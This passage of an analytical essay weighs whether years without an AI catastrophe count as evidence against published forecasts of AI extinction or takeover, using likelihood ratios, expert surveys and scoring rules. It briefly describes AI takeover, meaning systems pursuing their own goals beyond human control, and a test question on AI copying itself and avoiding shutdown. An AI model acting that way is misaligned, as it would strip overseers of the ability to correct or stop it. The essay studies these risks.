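The two views differ greatly only for someone who seriously expected extinction within about a year of ChatGPT's release. For someone undecided between an annual risk of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, they differ by less than 2 per cent. The choice between them matters more over a longer period. If the same two rates applied to extinction through nuclear war, someone who rejected the anthropic shadow would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 33 per cent after 80 years of survival, while someone who accepted it would leave the probability at 50.

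## Which forecasts have the quiet years tested?

Four years without a catastrophe can be strong evidence only against forecasts that gave a catastrophe a good chance of happening in that time. Few people made such forecasts. Most warnings cover a longer period, date from the past few months, or concern a kind of AI that does not exist yet.

To test a forecast, we have to work out what it implied for the years that have passed. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within a decade, spread evenly, is about 1 per cent a year, so one quiet year is barely evidence against it. Three quiet years are stronger evidence against a forecast, made in late 2023, of a 30 per cent chance within three years. That forecast gave three quiet years a probability of 70 per cent, while a rival that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent gave them 99 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is 0.71. Anyone who trusted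 the two forecasts equally in 2023 should now give the first a 41 per cent chance of being right.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made one of the few public forecasts that the quiet years have tested even modestly. In February 2024 he told *The Guardian* that humanity's remaining time looked more like five years than fifty, and that it could be two or ten. He gave no probabilities, but suppose he meant a 50 per cent chance that humanity would end within five years. If the risk were constant, humanity would have had a 68 per cent chance of surviving to December 2026. Its survival is therefore modest evidence against his forecast, and weaker evidence if the risk arrives only with superhuman AI, as he believes.

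### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, reproduces the whole post. If the risk is exactly 10 per cent and spread evenly over the decade, the chance of humanity surviving until early December was 99.7 per cent, so the forecast is almost untested.

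Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made a bolder forecast in Toronto in November. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. If development continues as fast as possible, he considers the chance "something like a coin flip". In an interview a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year if nobody slows down.

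The table shows how far an observer's confidence in each forecast would fall if its deadline passed without the event. The observer starts with even odds between the forecast and the view that the event can't happen in that period.

| Forecast | Deadline | Chance of no event if the forecast is right | Probability of the forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: 10% chance of extinction | September 2036 | 90% | 47% |
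| Christiano: 10% chance of takeover | November 2027 | 90% | 47% |
| Christiano: one-in-three chance of superintelligence without a slowdown | November 2027 | 67% | 40% |
| Christiano: even chance of takeover at full speed | November 2029 | 50% | 33% |

The superintelligence forecast will be a better early test of Christiano's views than the takeover forecast, though the two are connected. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano puts the takeover risk at "significantly more than" 10 per cent if developers race ahead. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving, then its arrival would have a more than 30 per cent chance of leading to a takeover within the same year. A year in which people built superintelligence and stayed in control would therefore be much stronger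 evidence against his views than a year in which nobody built it.

These forecasts are harder to test because they are conditional. Christiano hopes that governments will slow development. If they do and no takeover follows, his estimate of about a 50% chance of takeover under full-speed development will remain untested.

Quiet years could be a harder test of a forecast from a panel of experts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. University of Queensland (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. A catastrophic outcome means over a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. If each of the 18 risks had an independent 10 per cent chance,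 the probability of at least one such outcome by 2031 would be 85 per cent, but it would be only 10 per cent if all 18 would happen together or not at all. Five quiet years would be strong evidence against the forecast in the first case and almost none in the second, so testing it requires an estimate of how likely the risks are to occur together.

### Have earlier alarms already failed?

Some sceptics say events have already refuted earlier warnings. In Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, an essay from the months after GPT-5's release, the writer Rohit Krishnan points out that companies have trained models with more than 10^26 operations, "the supposed threshold of danger", without ill effects. Others cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first considered too risky to release in full.

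OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The company gave no probability or date for any disaster, and it described the delay as an experiment that might prove mistaken. Its later experience suggests that GPT-2 was less dangerous than it had feared, but the delay was a precaution, which can be sensible even if the harm never comes. The harms OpenAI listed did become common with better models. Scams and impersonation were the largest group of incidents that Atherton counted in the summer of 2026.

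The figure of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model above that threshold and to share the results of safety tests. No known model at the time had used that much computing power, so the threshold drew attention to the next generation. The order set a reporting rule and did not predict that models above the threshold would cause a disaster, so their safe use doesn't show that the order was wrong. Their safe use is evidence against anyone who did expect a disaster soon after companies crossed the threshold.

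Krishnan also cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the globe would be "dangerously small" for the explosive power people could command by 1980. He was right about the weapons, since the two superpowers had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads by then. His essay gave no date for a catastrophe and ended with the hope that humanity would come through, as it had before. But according to Krishnan, von Neumann had also been so sure the Soviet Union would use the bomb against the United States that he wanted to strike Moscow first. That forecast failed, and if American leaders had acted on it as he advised, they would have caused a catastrophe.

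Some people have made dated predictions about new technology that clearly failed:

- In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about 20, argued that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default, as the researcher Ben Garfinkel recounted in a 2022 essay. Neither happened.
- In November 2014 Elon Musk wrote in an online comment, which soon disappeared, that AI risked causing something seriously dangerous within five years, or ten at most. Both deadlines passed without an AI catastrophe, though "seriously dangerous" is vague enough to argue about.

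A third case is mixed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that within two to three years AI might supply the missing steps for a large biological attack. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help with biological weapons. By July 2026 there had been no known attack of this kind. But Amodei's forecast was about what AI would be able to do, and the absence of an attack is weak evidence about that.

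Failed alarms are a reason to discount new ones, but by how much? Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tries to answer this by counting past inventions that seemed threatening and did not cause extinction. With n such inventions and a standard prior, the estimated chance that the next one will cause extinction is

0.5/(n + 1)

The lowest estimate, 0.61 per cent, corresponds to a list of 81 inventions. The highest, 6.33 per cent, corresponds to a list of about seven, because Freitas-Groff also does the count with broad categories instead of single inventions. The weighted average is 3.94 per cent. Even the list of 81 rules out only a risk above 5.5 per cent per invention, at 99 per cent confidence. A long history of false alarms is therefore compatible with a risk of a few per cent from the next invention, and it doesn't settle whether AI is like the inventions on the list.

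### How well did forecasters predict AI?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.1 per cent. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the figures for extinction as 3 and 0.38 per cent. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but participants also answered short-range questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 of 172 questions whose answers became known.

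Both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached it in July 2025. On three other tests of AI's abilities, experts gave the actual results 2 to 3.5 times the probability that superforecasters did. Together, the results favour the experts' forecasts, by about 65 to 1 if the four questions were independent. The true ratio is much lower, because faster progress in general would raise all four scores.

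Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same ranking over the following 18 months. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, experts did better, and only AI company leaders generally overestimated it, by a little.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the experts were about as accurate as the other group, and individual accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. This was a weak test, because participants' scores were close together and most questions had little to do with AI. The experts could also be right that AI will improve quickly and wrong about whether it will kill people.

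Still, most forecasters should, by their own reasoning, raise their estimates of risk if AI progress speeds up. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel for the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The experts' median answer was 2 per cent if progress to 2030 was slow and 10 per cent if it was rapid. An expert who held those views and thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the overall risk at 6 per cent. If that expert then raised the chance of rapid progress to 80 per cent, the overall estimate should rise to 8.4 per cent. Four quiet years lower a risk of this size by far less, so news about what AI can do has mattered more to these forecasts than the absence of disasters.

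### Did estimates of risk fall?

If quiet years had reassured experts, repeated surveys should show lower estimates of the risk. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent both in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and in 2023. But different people answered each time, and a median can stay at a round number while many answers change.

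*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that a related question in the 2023 survey, about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, also had a median answer of 5 per cent, but a mean of 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked nearly the same question, gave a median answer of between 40 and 60 per cent. Who answers can therefore matter far more than a few quiet years. For the same reason, we can't infer that experts' estimates fell just because AI experts gave 12 per cent in 2022 and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 5 per cent for a similar question in 2026.

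Asking the same people twice is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with the same people's answers the following spring. On a ten-level scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, experts moved up by 0.20 and superforecasters by 0.39. Another quiet year had not persuaded them that AI would have little impact. The scale covers both good and bad effects, so the increase doesn't show greater fear.

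Christiano's estimate has risen. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, with no deadline. He now puts the chance of one in a single year at close to half that. Constantin reports that he changed his estimate because AI had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month and because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Raising an estimate during quiet years is consistent with Bayes' rule if other evidence outweighs the quiet, but that evidence then has to justify the whole increase.

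### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Forecasters who give a disaster a low probability will look good in most years, even if their number is much too low. The *logarithmic score* shows why:

score = ln(probability the forecaster gave to what happened)

Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1 per cent chance each year and another gives it 10 per cent. Under a logarithmic score, where higher is better, they get −0.01 and −0.105 for a quiet year, so the first gains about 0.095 on the second. For a year with a disaster they get −4.6 and −2.3, so the first falls behind by 2.3. The first forecaster needs about 24 quiet years to make up for one disaster, so comparing the two after four quiet years would tell us little about which is better.

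The *Brier score*, which many tournaments use, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is even less informative about small probabilities. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it 1 per cent scores 0.98 and one who gave it 0.1 per cent scores 0.998. The scores are nearly equal, although the second forecaster thought the disaster a tenth as likely. This partly explains why individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and a rule like that scores well on such questions until one of the events occurs.

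The economist Tim Harford adds that setting a deadline and waiting is no use for forecasts of human extinction. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he suggests that we might learn something about the larger risks from smaller losses of life or money, which we can observe. For example, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. We can check such forecasts against the FBI's figures each year, although success at predicting fraud may not carry over to predicting pandemics.

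AI models can now make forecasts on hundreds of such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) combines the answers of four leading models. Their combined forecast in September was a 0.01 per cent chance that AI would cause the death of a tenth of humanity within 12 months, and a 0.47 per cent chance by the end of 2030. In July, an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's ordinary questions, but researchers don't yet know how far this success carries over to less conventional ones, as Alexander points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). The one-year figure is a thousandth of Christiano's 10 per cent for a takeover. The two events differ, but even if they were the same, a single quiet year would barely help us choose between the forecasts.

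### Can anything prove either side wrong?

Critics say that people who warn of catastrophe can always move the date, and Pinker made the same complaint about forecasts of nuclear terrorism. The criticism is fair when someone moves the date without becoming less confident. Forecasts that start only at some future milestone, such as the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75 per cent, are also open to fair criticism if their supporters won't say what they expect to see before then.

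Sceptics' forecasts have the same problem. Marcus maintains that AI will not kill all humans by 2030. Hubinger's estimate, spread evenly over time, gives about a 96 per cent chance of the same outcome, so survival to the end of 2030 would be little evidence for Marcus's view over Hubinger's. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), the journalist Carl Franzen argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. Nobody can test that claim directly until such an AI exists, and the test could be fatal if the claim is false.

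Claims about what AI can do are easier to refute, and later evidence has counted against some sceptical ones. In November 2025 El Louadi wrote that there was no sign of AI speeding up its own improvement. A year later METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and it attributed most of the change to AI's help with the research. People still direct that research, so this is not yet the runaway process that I. J. Good described. But sceptics who relied on the absence of acceleration should now be less confident.

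In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find evidence that both sides would accept. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it brought together 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups.

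Both groups still named findings that would change their minds, though mostly different ones. Sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. Their disagreement was also largely about timing, as their forecasts for the next thousand years were fairly close. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of severe harm to humanity from AI in that period, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent.

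The people and groups in this debate do disagree about several things that we can check before the end of the century:

| Date | Question | What each side expects |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | Does superintelligence exist? | Christiano: about one in three without a slowdown. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel: about one in five by 2039 that most of the panel will agree even human-level AI exists |
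| 2030 | Has METR or a similar group found that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown? | A yes would worry the sceptics, and a no would reassure the concerned group |
| 2030 | Has Nick Bostrom said that artificial general intelligence exists? | Experts in the 2022 tournament: 9%. Superforecasters: 1% |
| 2045 | Has AI replaced people as the main force shaping the future? | Concerned group: even odds by then. Sceptics: even odds only by 2450 |

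These tests are lopsided. If Bostrom says yes by 2030, the answer will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by less than 1.1 to 1. The 2045 question is much more even. If people are still clearly in charge then, the concerned group will have given that outcome only a 50 per cent chance, which would be a more serious failure than any the years since 2022 could have produced.

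The two sides agree more about smaller disasters. In 2026 the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Both put a quarter of that probability before about 2031, which implies a chance by then of about 16 per cent for the experts and 18 per cent for the superforecasters. A few more years without such an event would therefore count slightly against both groups, and in favour of people who think AI is safer than either group does.
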